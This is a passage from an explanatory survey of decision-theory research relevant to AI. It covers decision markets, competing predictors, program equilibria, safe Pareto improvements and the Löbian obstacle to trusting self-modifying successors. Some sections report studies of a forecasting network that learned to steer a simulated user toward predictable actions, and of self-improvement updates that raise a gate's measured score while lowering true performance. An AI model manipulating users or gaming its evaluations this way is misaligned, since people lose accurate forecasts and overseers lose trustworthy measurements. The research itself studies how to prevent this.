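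In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single expert if the manager always chooses the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the manager doesn't have to build a list of good and bad outcomes into the payment.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed choosing between actions with a decision market, which runs a separate prediction market for each action and cancels the bets on the actions not taken. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes how this can reward dishonest forecasts when a manager hires one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert knows that A's chance is 70%. If the expert honestly corrects the forecast for A, the manager still hires B, the bets on A are void, and the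 expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert profits from having improved A's forecast.

### Taking every action sometimes

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose at random, giving every action at least a small chance, and to divide the score by the probability of the chosen action. Suppose the manager with two projects chooses the better-looking one 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. An honest expert then expects

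0.99 × 0.52/0.99 + 0.01 × 0.82/0.01 = 1.34 points.

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing them. If the expert claims that A has a 5% chance, the expected score for A now falls from 0.52 to −0.085, and the total falls to 0.735.

Chen and colleagues prove that every action must have some chance of being taken. If the manager would never choose a certain project, two experts who disagree only about that project would face the same expected payments, so no payment could make both of them strictly prefer the truth.

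A small chance of choosing the worse project makes the payments more extreme. At 1%, the manager multiplies the score by 100 whenever the unlikely project comes up, and if the chance can get arbitrarily close to zero, the manager's possible loss has no limit. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that transfers this risk to a third party. The manager also has to carry out the worse project when it comes up, which few people would do if it were disastrous.

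Chen and colleagues' guarantee also applies to only one forecast at a time. An expert who trades repeatedly may still mislead the other traders at first and then profit by correcting their mistakes.

### Selling the expert shares

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen and colleagues, 2014) also examines asking one expert to recommend an action, which avoids choosing at random. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) works out which payments make an expert recommend the best action and forecast its outcome honestly, assuming the manager always follows the recommendation. All such payments amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the manager's project.

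For example, one share pays $1 if the project succeeds. The expert can buy any fraction of a share, and the price per share rises from zero, reaching *x* dollars once the expert owns *x* shares. An expert who recommends project A, with its 60% chance, buys until the price reaches 60 cents. Those 0.6 shares cost 18 cents in total and return 36 cents on average, for an expected profit of 18 cents. Recommending project B would earn an expected profit of only half a cent. The expert therefore recommends A, and the size of the purchase reveals the 60% forecast.

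If there are more than two outcomes, the manager can learn only the expected value of the recommended action this way. If the manager also paid for an accurate forecast of how much the value might vary, an expert choosing between two almost equally good actions would recommend the more predictable one, even if it was slightly worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that strictly rewarding accuracy about any detail of the forecast beyond the expected value would give the expert a reason to make bad recommendations.

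Similar limits apply to several experts if each might hold any belief about which action is best. None of them may sell shares short, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad action. The manager also can't pay experts according to how much they change the forecast, as prediction markets do. Even experts whose information turns out to be useless must expect to earn something. The manager can reduce this waste by offering each expert payments based on how useful their information was expected to be.

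With shares, the manager never has to take an action that looks bad, but the payment depends on how good the outcome is. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) considers this dependence a serious problem for AI, because people find it hard to specify what they want. The manager could judge the outcome afterwards and pay accordingly, without writing down a complete list of values. But Hudson also worries about outcomes that change the manager's values or ability to report them honestly, and judging afterwards doesn't protect against those.

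### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution is to pay two or more predictors according to how much better each does than the others. With two predictors, each receives its own quadratic score minus its rival's, so their payments always add up to zero. If both are honest, each has an expected payment of zero whichever project the manager chooses, so neither gains from an outcome that is easier to predict.

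The manager uses the most favourable forecast for each project and chooses the project that looks best. Suppose both predictors falsely claim that project A has a 5% chance of success, so the manager chooses B. Either predictor could gain by telling the truth about A, because the manager would then choose A. The honest predictor would expect 0.52 points, which is 0.605 more than its rival's −0.085.

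Exaggeration doesn't work either. If both predictors claim that B has a 70% chance, the manager chooses B. One predictor can then report the true 10% without changing the decision, because the manager still uses the other's 70%. The honest predictor expects a lead of 0.82 − 0.1 = 0.72 points.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager chooses the best action and all the predictors are honest about it. This avoids Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result, which applies to a single expert. Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this only if it is zero-sum, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

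The manager can find the best of 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting the remaining actions in half and asking which half to keep. The manager can get honest forecasts for other actions too by choosing at random among those that seem acceptable, without ever risking a disastrous one.

Hudson's proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a predictor can gain by lying. Suppose developer A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and developer B has a 75% chance. One predictor knows this, while its honest rival agrees about B but thinks A's chance is only 60%. If both report what they believe, the manager hires B and both get zero. But if the better-informed predictor claims that A has a 76% chance, the manager hires A, the worse developer. That claim is wrong by six percentage points and the rival's forecast by ten, so the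 better-informed predictor expects to outscore its rival by about 0.013 points.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A neural network forecast the outcome of each action, and a simulated user with random preferences chose an action based on the forecasts. Hudson trained the network to account for its effect on the user's choice. Without competition, it became accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate overall, because it steered the user towards predictable actions. The user's results stopped improving early. When Hudson trained the network to beat a copy of itself, it became more accurate about all the actions, and the user's results kept improving.

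Competition also reduced manipulation in a network that had already learned to manipulate. The most effective version compared two slightly different forecasts from the same network, produced by randomly switching off some of its units. This worked faster and better than removing the network's reward for its effect on the user's choice. Competition between identical forecasts worked only about as well as removing that reward because, according to Hudson, the two methods change the network in nearly the same way.

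In this simulation, then, developers could have prevented most of the manipulation by not rewarding it. But Hudson lists other ways a system could come to influence people, even if nobody deliberately trains it to. For example, a system might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or developers might keep only the systems that score best. The simulation doesn't test these cases.

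All of these payment schemes also assume that a predictor cares only about its score. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have a personal interest in the decision. In Hudson's scheme, a predictor that wanted the manager to choose project B could claim that B has a 61% chance. Against an honest rival it would expect to lose about 0.52 points, so it would lie if getting B chosen was worth more than that to it. The manager could deter lying by multiplying all the payments, but to know how large to make them, the manager would need some idea of how much the predictor wants B. The manager wouldn't have that for an AI system whose goals are unknown.

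## Is it enough to choose the program, or must the agent have a theory?

A manager who sets two predictors against each other only needs to choose payments that make honesty an equilibrium, not a theory of how a predictor should think about its own influence. Work on program games takes the same external perspective. The safety community has more often taken the internal perspective and asked how an agent should decide when others can read, copy or predict it. The main disagreement about the academic work is whether it answered that question or replaced it with an easier one.

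### The designer's question

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out two problems with the obvious plan for an agent that can read its opponent's code, which is to predict the opponent's action and choose the best reply. Two agents with this plan could simulate each other forever, and best replies lead to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma anyway. Oesterheld told Filan that it is a very hard philosophical question how to reason when you and others can read each other's minds.

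The designer's question is much better defined, because ordinary game theory covers the choice of a program. Researchers can prove that two copies of εGroundedFairBot are in equilibrium without deciding whether the program is rational. Causal and evidential decision theorists can both accept the proof, at least if the two designers choose independently. If the designers think alike, their choice of program is a Newcomb-like problem too.

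The external perspective also fits the situation of people who build AI systems. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) notes that settings from virtual assistants to autonomous vehicles fit a model in which people delegate to machines that interact on their behalf.

Conitzer and Oesterheld concede that their approach "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason." They think this may be appropriate, since people are in the designer's position. But they would value an internal theory for both practical and theoretical reasons. Ideally, a learning system would work out for itself that it can use a program like εGroundedFairBot.

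### The agent's question

A designer can choose every line of a ten-line program, but the designer of a highly capable agent chooses a goal and a method of learning and leaves most decisions to the agent. Alice, the card player in Demski and Garrabrant's example, needed an earlier self who had foreseen every situation she could end up in. The designer would likewise have to foresee every situation the agent could end up in. When something unforeseen happens, the agent will reason in some way, and a theory about designers doesn't specify how.

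The agent may also reason that it should abandon the designer's plan, just as Alice wants to show her card once she sees that it is Low. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she should keep to the plan. Under the closely related functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best result, taking into account every place where that procedure runs. An agent that follows either theory is supposed to cooperate with its copy without needing a special program to do so.

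One way to reconcile the two perspectives is to say that a theory of policies and a theory of single acts answer different questions, so their answers can differ without conflict. *coherent care*, a LessWrong post, rejects this, arguing that an agent is essentially a collection of related decisions with a continuity of purpose. This matters in practice if an agent can revise its own plans. Unlike a short fixed program, such an agent may abandon the policy its designer had good reason to install if it judges each act separately.

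### Two countries and a desert

UDT and FDT become much harder to apply when several agents use them. A game from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, shows why. Geologists have found oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do so with or without raising an army. Aliceland picks the row:

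| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country without an army gets invaded if the other has one, so both raise armies. Each then decides whether to demand the desert. If exactly one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both do, they fight a war and get −3 each.

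An agent that predicts its opponent and gives the best reply does badly here. Bobbesia can send an agent that always demands the desert with an army, and Aliceland's predictor will refrain and get 0. An updateless agent can avoid this by committing to demand the desert whatever it learns about its opponent. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes UDT as deciding "before" other agents, in a logical sense rather than by the clock, which lets it bully agents that respond to what they observe. But two updateless agents have to decide at the same time, and they go to war if both commit to demanding the desert.

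Oesterheld told Filan that UDT and FDT are not fully specified, especially with several agents, so it is unclear what they recommend. Their proponents could say that an ideal agent would already have all the commitments it needs, but nobody has worked out which commitments those are when the other agent is making commitments too. There is no single agreed version even for one agent. SMK, another writer on LessWrong, distinguishes a formulation that conditions on the output of the agent's algorithm from one based on what that output would cause. This distinction is close to the old dispute between evidential and causal decision theory.

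This objection also applies to the external perspective, although less severely. Game theory can verify that two programs are in equilibrium, but the folk theorems allow so many equilibria that a designer still doesn't know which program to submit. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains why negotiating may not help. Players will accept a deal only if they prefer it to what they expect to happen otherwise. Suppose each country expects to win the desert and get 2 points. No outcome gives the two countries more than 2 points combined, so no deal can satisfy both. A country might also pretend to be this confident to get a better deal.

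### Improving the game without predicting it

Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposal avoids the question of who would win. In their story, each parliament appoints a commission to make the decision and trusts the commission's judgment more than its own. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do its best for the country. War is then possible, because even two brilliant commissions may fail to settle on the same equilibrium.

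The parliaments can instead give both commissions new instructions. Neither may raise an army. Each may only send the country's leader to demand the desert, or refrain. If both leaders demand it, the commissions must treat the result as if it were a war, with −3 points each. The commissions might be paid according to this scale, for instance. They now face the same choice as before, with leaders in place of armies, so they should play it the same way:

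| What the commissions would have done | Countries' payoffs | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the probability of war was *w*, each country gains 4*w* points on average. For example, in the equilibrium where each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, *w* is 1/16 and each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. Neither parliament needs to know *w* or say who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off no matter how the original game would have been played.

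Each parliament tells its commission to follow the new instructions only if the other parliament has given matching ones, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A parliament that deviates faces an army and gets at most 0, which is also the least it can get under the new arrangement. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that for any safe Pareto improvement, some program equilibrium achieves it, as long as the original game guarantees each player at least the payoff the others could hold them down to.

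Sometimes one side can do this alone. Oesterheld described to Filan an AI system that manages your money. Someone who says you owe them $20 may threaten to report your online bank account if the AI doesn't pay. You open a second account that you don't care about, and visibly instruct the AI to care about it as much as the real one and to ignore threats against the real one. Protecting the second account is called a surrogate goal. The other person can threaten the AI as effectively as before, but if it refuses to pay and they carry out the threat, you lose nothing you care about.

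### What the agents must have in common

These results require two assumptions about the commissions' choices, but not a theory of how they choose. The first is that the commissions never use a strictly dominated strategy, and that removing one from the game wouldn't change what they do. The second is that they play isomorphic games the same way once no player has a dominated strategy left. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the strategies, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant can turn one game into the other.

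Labels can matter, though, because people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, and sending an army may stand out differently from sending a leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the choice should be part of the game's description, in which case their assumption wouldn't apply to the payoffs alone.

Filan put a more serious objection to Oesterheld, from Vojtěch Kovařík, that agents may play differently because they know that safe Pareto improvements exist. In the desert example, once a clash between leaders is harmless, demanding the desert earns a country one point more than refraining, whatever the other country does. Each parliament would therefore like to appoint a more aggressive commission, or secretly tell its commission that a clash isn't so bad. Oesterheld accepts that this can make the method unusable. If you could hire any of ten AI systems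 to manage your money, someone threatening you might suspect that you had picked a stubborn one because of the surrogate goal, and refuse to go along with that goal. He thinks the method can still work if others can see which system you use when a surrogate goal isn't possible.

Filan also worried that people following the method would deliberately misalign their own AI in a game they may not fully understand. Oesterheld replied that a realistic instruction would be more general, such as telling the AI to look for a safe Pareto improvement whenever it faces a strategic situation. This is more practical, but it leaves much of the internal question to the agent, which has to recognise the game, work out what it would have done by default and judge which changes are safe.

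Sauerberg and Oesterheld have a version that doesn't give agents false goals. Two players play Chicken. If both dare, they get −9 each. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede, because they always get more by swerving.

Before playing, the two players agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit to actions and payments that depend on what they write. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "swerve", similar payments give them 4 each. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery that has a 5/12 chance of a crash and is worth −2 to each player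 on average. Every original payoff *v* becomes *v*/2 + 2.5, which is never lower than *v* in this game.

The players need the lottery, although it looks perverse. If two "dares" led to 4 points each, both players would write "dare", and a player who expected 5 in the original game would be worse off. With honest goals, then, the players must keep part of the danger that false goals would remove. In experiments on random games, the new methods, especially payments between players, found improvements substantially more often than earlier ones.

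Someone who sets the rules for other people's agents can use the same reasoning. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study a principal who must decide which of several games a group of agents will play. They consider predicting which equilibrium the agents will choose "unsolved and probably unsolvable." The principal instead assumes connections between games, such as that isomorphic games have matching outcomes, and chains these connections to show that one game always turns out better than another. For arbitrary assumptions, deciding whether this holds is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. But for the usual assumptions about dominated strategies and isomorphic games, simple rules such as chaining are enough to find every such improvement, and an efficient algorithm exists.

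### Bargaining over the improvement

There may be several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to use. Suppose a different instruction would let Aliceland peacefully take the whole desert whenever both leaders demand it. Both countries would also prefer this to war, but Bobbesia would rather split the desert. Filan suspected that the players would face the same bargaining problem when choosing an improvement, including threats to go to war if they didn't get their favourite.

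Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that the problem is real, but answer that a player can accept whichever safe improvement the other side wants and still gain. If the only alternatives to war are splitting the desert or letting one country have it, even a country that gives up the desert gets 0 instead of −3. Oesterheld contrasted this with two founders dividing a startup. If you need 20% to make joining worthwhile and announce that you will accept 20%, you may gain nothing from the deal. Giving way is a good policy only when the outcome you avoid is much worse than anything the other side is likely to demand, which is often true of wars but not of many commercial disputes.

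*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) builds the improvement into the programs through a method called renegotiation. Each program first works out what the default programs would do. If the result would be wasteful and the other program also renegotiates, both switch to an outcome that is better for both. The default programs still determine who wins the desert, and the programs change the result only when both would have sent armies. This avoids giving anyone a false goal, but the two programs still need compatible rules for choosing the replacement.

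### What would narrow the disagreement

With safe Pareto improvements, a designer can sometimes do without a theory of the agent's reasoning, as long as the agent's choices are consistent across similar games. The most useful test of the external perspective would be to see whether capable agents remain consistent when they know why their instructions have changed. If they do, designers could prevent some conflicts without knowing how the agents choose. But designers would need to understand how the agents reason if the agents become more aggressive, as Kovařík's objection suggests.

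Defenders of the internal perspective would need a version of UDT or FDT precise enough to settle the desert game. It would have to specify what two agents do when they have different starting beliefs and each can commit, with a proof that they avoid war without relying on matching programs from their designers. The theory of boundedly rational inductive agents described earlier is internal and precise, but it allows such agents to reach almost any outcome when they play each other. A learning rule that reliably found safe Pareto improvements by itself would do the most to reconcile the two sides, because designers could choose it from outside and the agent would do the reasoning.

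## Which problems computer scientists took up and which they left

The safety community published lists of the problems it wanted solved. Computer scientists worked on several of them and did much less with others. They usually changed the question in the problems they took up, for example by replacing the agent's question with the designer's.

The first list is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical agenda that MIRI published in December 2014. Six supporting papers accompanied it, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda got its present title in 2016. The second list is the four areas of *Embedded Agency*.

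Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that researchers could make immediate progress on and that would be unsafe to leave to early AI systems. They also wanted problems that few people were working on, so they left out program verification, which already had an active research community. Some of the academic neglect is therefore a result of how they chose the problems. They didn't apply this last criterion strictly, since on logical uncertainty they cite work going back to 1955, including a book by Joseph Halpern.

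The table compares both lists with the academic work. For trust in successors, it uses *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

| Problem | Academic form | Representative work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between agents that can read each other | Nash equilibrium between programs | Cooper and colleagues | How the agent itself should reason |
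| Choice among copies | Games with imperfect recall | Tewolde and colleagues | Copies that are only roughly alike |
| Learning in a world too big to model | Regret bounds for small learners | Dong and colleagues | Environments that read or alter the agent |
| Logical uncertainty | Utility that includes the cost of computing | Halpern and Pass | Where the probabilities come from |
| Predictions that affect what they predict | Scoring rules and fixed points | Oesterheld and colleagues | Predictors with goals beyond their score |
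| Trust in a successor | A program that accepts or rejects updates | Moser and colleagues | Successors too capable to test exhaustively |
| Logical counterfactuals | Choosing a program from outside | Conitzer and Oesterheld | What would follow if a given algorithm had a different output |
| Updateless choice | The best advance plan in a known game | Tewolde and colleagues | Situations nobody foresaw |
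| Naturalized induction | Agents that predict their own actions | Meulemans and coauthors | A version that a real computer could run |

Value learning and corrigibility were also on the 2014 list. They reached mainstream venues through work on assistance games, in which a machine learns what a person wants while helping them, and through causal analysis of agents' incentives.

The academic version of updateless choice assumes that someone can write down the whole game. An agent with two actions and ten possible observations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies, and with 100 possible observations it has more than 10³⁰. Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless decision theory leaves the choice among these policies to the agent's earlier self, which knows less and may be less capable.

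Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction assumes that the learner is outside every environment it considers. An embedded learner should consider only environments that could contain it. Soares and Fallenstein ask which environments those are and how the learner should judge which are simplest. One partial answer from the safety community uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. They answer at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Agents with such an oracle can model one another consistently, but they need unlimited computing power, so unlike Emmy, they aren't smaller than their world.

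### Trusting a successor

*Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, is about how to ensure that an agent reasons reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than yourself. Programmers can verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying an AI general that runs a whole war is a different kind of problem, because the general's value lies in strategies that nobody else thought of.

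Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only if it can prove, in some formal system, that this is safe. Before it hands over to a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same system, it can't check every decision in advance without doing all of the successor's work. It needs a general reason for trust, namely that for any valve, if the successor proves that opening it is safe, then opening it is safe.

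Löb's theorem, which led an agent to take $5 instead of $10 in an earlier example, makes this impossible. Let S stand for "opening valve 12 is safe" and □S for "the system proves S". By the theorem, if the system proves □S → S, it also proves S. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof, which relies on a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to □L → S. In outline:

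1. If the system proves L, it also proves □L → S, because the two are equivalent.
2. If the system proves L, it can also prove that it does, which is □L. Combining this with the first step gives a proof of S. So □L → □S.
3. The starting assumption was □S → S, so □L → S.
4. But that is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L. It therefore proves □L, and by the third step it proves S.

The first program can establish that it should trust the successor's proof about valve 12 only if it can already prove that valve 12 is safe. If it could establish that it should trust such proofs for every valve, it would prove that every valve is safe, including the dangerous ones. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the first program.

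A program could choose a successor that uses a weaker formal system, which the program can prove reliable. But if every generation does this, each is weaker than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 as "tiling", in which each agent approves a successor of the same kind. They found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a paper in logic, considers a more restricted case in which the successor may think but not act.

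An agent could also trust its later self without proof, but this leads to what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. If it trusts its later self to press it, it can wait until tomorrow. It can reason the same way every day, so it may never press the button.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. It sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless ones. However, Soares and Fallenstein had reported that many of the same difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics, so whether probabilities help probably depends on how the agent combines them with proof.

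Ahrenbach argues that standard logics of knowledge, which game theorists also use, have the same problem. These logics assume that whatever an agent knows is true, the principle the plant program needed. If the agent can also reason about sentences like L, it follows that the agent knows everything, including contradictions. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. He also argues that game theorists can't simply exclude self-reference, because common knowledge is self-referential (something is common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge). This argument is weaker than it looks, because common knowledge doesn't depend on itself through an "if" or a "not", as L does, and logics that include it are consistent. Game theorists can keep using them as long as their agents don't reason about sentences like L.

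Moser and colleagues turn the problem into a question about programs. A gate examines each proposed update to an agent and must always stop and either approve or reject it. They prove that no gate can approve every improvement and nothing else. Suppose the current agent outputs 0 and an improvement is any program that outputs 1. The proposed update is a program that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Even a gate that tosses coins cannot keep its chance of error to one-third or less on every update.

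The guarantees hold again if the gate runs a limited number of candidates, each for a limited time, but then they cover only what the gate measures. For example, each new version might pass one more of the gate's tests but fail two more tasks that the gate never tests. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates, each of which raises the measured score and lowers the true score.

This work mostly doesn't address the Löbian obstacle. A gate that rejects everything never approves a bad update, so the impossibility applies only to gates that must also approve every improvement. The plant program could tolerate rejecting some good successors, but it can't justify trusting even a copy of itself on general grounds. Running every candidate also avoids the main question of how to judge a successor whose behaviour you can't work out in advance.

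Other recent writing on self-improvement abandons exact proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes the Löbian obstacle and accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead.

### What if the algorithm did something else?

A deterministic program gives only one output for a given input. To compare its options, it has to work out what would follow if it gave a different output, but that assumption is mathematically false, like the claim that 91 is prime.

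Suppose two programs, written by different people, each cooperate if 91 is composite. To work out what would happen if the first defected, you could change its output and leave everything else alone, as causal reasoning does. The second program would then still cooperate, even though the same calculation determines both outputs. Or you could suppose that 91 is prime. The second program would then defect too, but 7 × 13 could no longer be 91, and every other program that multiplies those numbers would be affected.

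The right answer seems to lie somewhere in between, and a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to specify where. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether an algorithm counts as a copy if it is written in another programming language or does the same thing only 98% of the time. Halpern and Pass's impossible states can represent a world in which 91 is prime, but the modeller still has to decide what else differs in that world.

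An agent that already knows what it will do can't use ordinary conditional probability to evaluate the alternatives. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent therefore expects going right to be terrible, whatever is on the right-hand path, because it would mean the agent was broken.

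Trying every action occasionally gives the agent real evidence, but sometimes only about the effect of doing something once, when it needs to know the effect of doing it regularly. In another of their examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might pay well, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. But if the agent concluded that stealing pays and did it regularly, nobody would hire it. Bell and colleagues' self-driving cars had the same problem with careful driving.

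Program games avoid all this because a designer outside the game can replace one program with another and see what changes. Demski and Garrabrant object that a designer who can do this has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which they call "most of the work". The boundedly rational inductive agents described earlier avoid the question by comparing promised rewards with actual ones.

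### Why some problems and not others?

Computer scientists may have chosen the problems that fit their existing theories and conferences. Research on programs whose code other players can read led to a new kind of game with ordinary Nash equilibria, and research on agents that forget led to polynomials that complexity theorists knew how to classify.

The best evidence for this explanation is that game theorists have made good use of Löb's theorem itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses a program that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays a copy of itself, each needs a proof about the other, which looks circular. But a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that both find the proof if the limit is high enough. The theorem produces an equilibrium here because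 the programs make the claim true by acting on the proof. Much the same mathematics is an obstacle when the claim is that a valve is safe, because proving that doesn't make the valve safe.

Some of the problems also fitted academic computer science because researchers there were already studying them. Program equilibrium and continual learning are both older than the lists, so counting all work on these topics as a response to the lists would exaggerate the lists' influence.

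Difficulty explains less about which problems computer scientists took up. Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists do little work on how players choose between equilibria partly because it seems intractable. But computer scientists are used to problems that are hard to compute, and a proof of hardness is a publishable result. A problem like logical counterfactuals is less attractive because nobody can say what would count as a solution. The Löbian obstacle doesn't have this drawback, since it has a precise statement and had partial solutions by 2013.

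A third possibility is that computer scientists doubted that the remaining problems mattered. Soares and Fallenstein concede that the Löbian results may look like artifacts of formal logic, which practical agents won't use for most of their reasoning. They answer that an agent may need something close to formal proof for its riskiest decisions, as people do for autopilot software. But artificial examples alone evidently don't deter academics, who have studied absent-minded drivers and sellers who predict their customers. Doubts about relevance may still have affected when academics took up the problems. Moser and colleagues motivate their work with current AI systems that write code and propose changes to their own components. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites the 2013 tiling paper.

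Fit therefore seems the best single explanation, although nine problems are too few to rule out the others. It may also be circular, because a problem looks like a good fit once someone has found a way to make it fit.

### Rigor and the hardest part

Changing the questions made it possible to prove things about them, including some results that would have been hard to guess, such as that being able to simulate another player can leave you worse off. Soares and Fallenstein wanted progress of this kind. They recall that Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, because the moves of a game don't necessarily follow from one another. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution in terms of trees of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers then knew what their shortcuts were approximating.

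The opposing view is that the academic versions of these problems skip the hardest step. Demski and Garrabrant complain that game theory handles a world full of agents by treating them as a special category, separate from everything else. They consider this almost as bad as putting the agent outside its world.

The choice of problems may matter more as AI systems improve. Oesterheld expects human-level AI to be at least as good as people at well-defined tasks, such as finding better algorithms for computing equilibria. He is less confident that people could simply hand it the conceptual problems he works on. If he is right, the problems that best fit academic theory are also the easiest to leave to AI.

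Trust in successors is the most serious omission, because the adopted results depend on it. The proof that two copies of εGroundedFairBot cooperate holds only while neither program changes. A designer who changes ten lines of code can redo the proof, but an agent that rewrites itself would have to redo it alone and would need a reason to trust the result. A check on successors that rejected many good ones would still be valuable if it could approve some it couldn't simulate and prove that they kept the original guarantees.

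## How the questions entered departments: theses, grants and careers

Organisations concerned about advanced AI paid to set up FOCAL at Carnegie Mellon. Most of the other work on these questions began without funding from such organisations, although some of them later supported the same researchers.

### The money behind FOCAL

Conitzer finished his PhD at Carnegie Mellon in 2006 under Tuomas Sandholm and later became a professor at Duke University. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, he returned to lead FOCAL with $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research in Basel and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation in London. He said at the time that independent AI systems rarely interacted, but he worried that they would interact much more in the future.

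The Cooperative AI Foundation lists its grant as running from 2021 to 2025 and says the lab aims to learn how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems". The lab also ran workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* advertised a postdoctoral post there and encouraged students to apply for PhDs. The lab's assistant director, Oesterheld, was still a doctoral student in 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Caspar Oesterheld*.

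Conitzer was already working on the questions before the foundation's grant began in 2021. He had published on Sleeping Beauty in 2015, and his papers with Oesterheld on causal decision theory and safe Pareto improvements came out the year the grant began. Sandholm, his former supervisor, had co-written the 2010 impossibility proof, one of the main results on paying for advice. Without the grant, Conitzer would probably have kept writing such papers at Duke, but he would have had less money for students and visitors, and Carnegie Mellon might not have had a lab devoted to the subject.

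### Halpern and the safety organisations

Program games date from 1984 and continual learning from the 1990s, so both began without the safety community. Lewandowski and colleagues cite *Embedded Agency* in their paper on the big world hypothesis, but Javed and Sutton had already proposed the hypothesis within continual learning.

The US National Science Foundation funded Halpern and Pass's work on machine games. In the grant abstract on Grantome, they trace the concern with computation in game theory at least to Herbert Simon, the economist who made limited rationality a subject of research. They give the example of chess players, who aren't irrational just because they fail to find the best move. They expected the work to help with cryptography, the social sciences and network security, and didn't mention AI safety.

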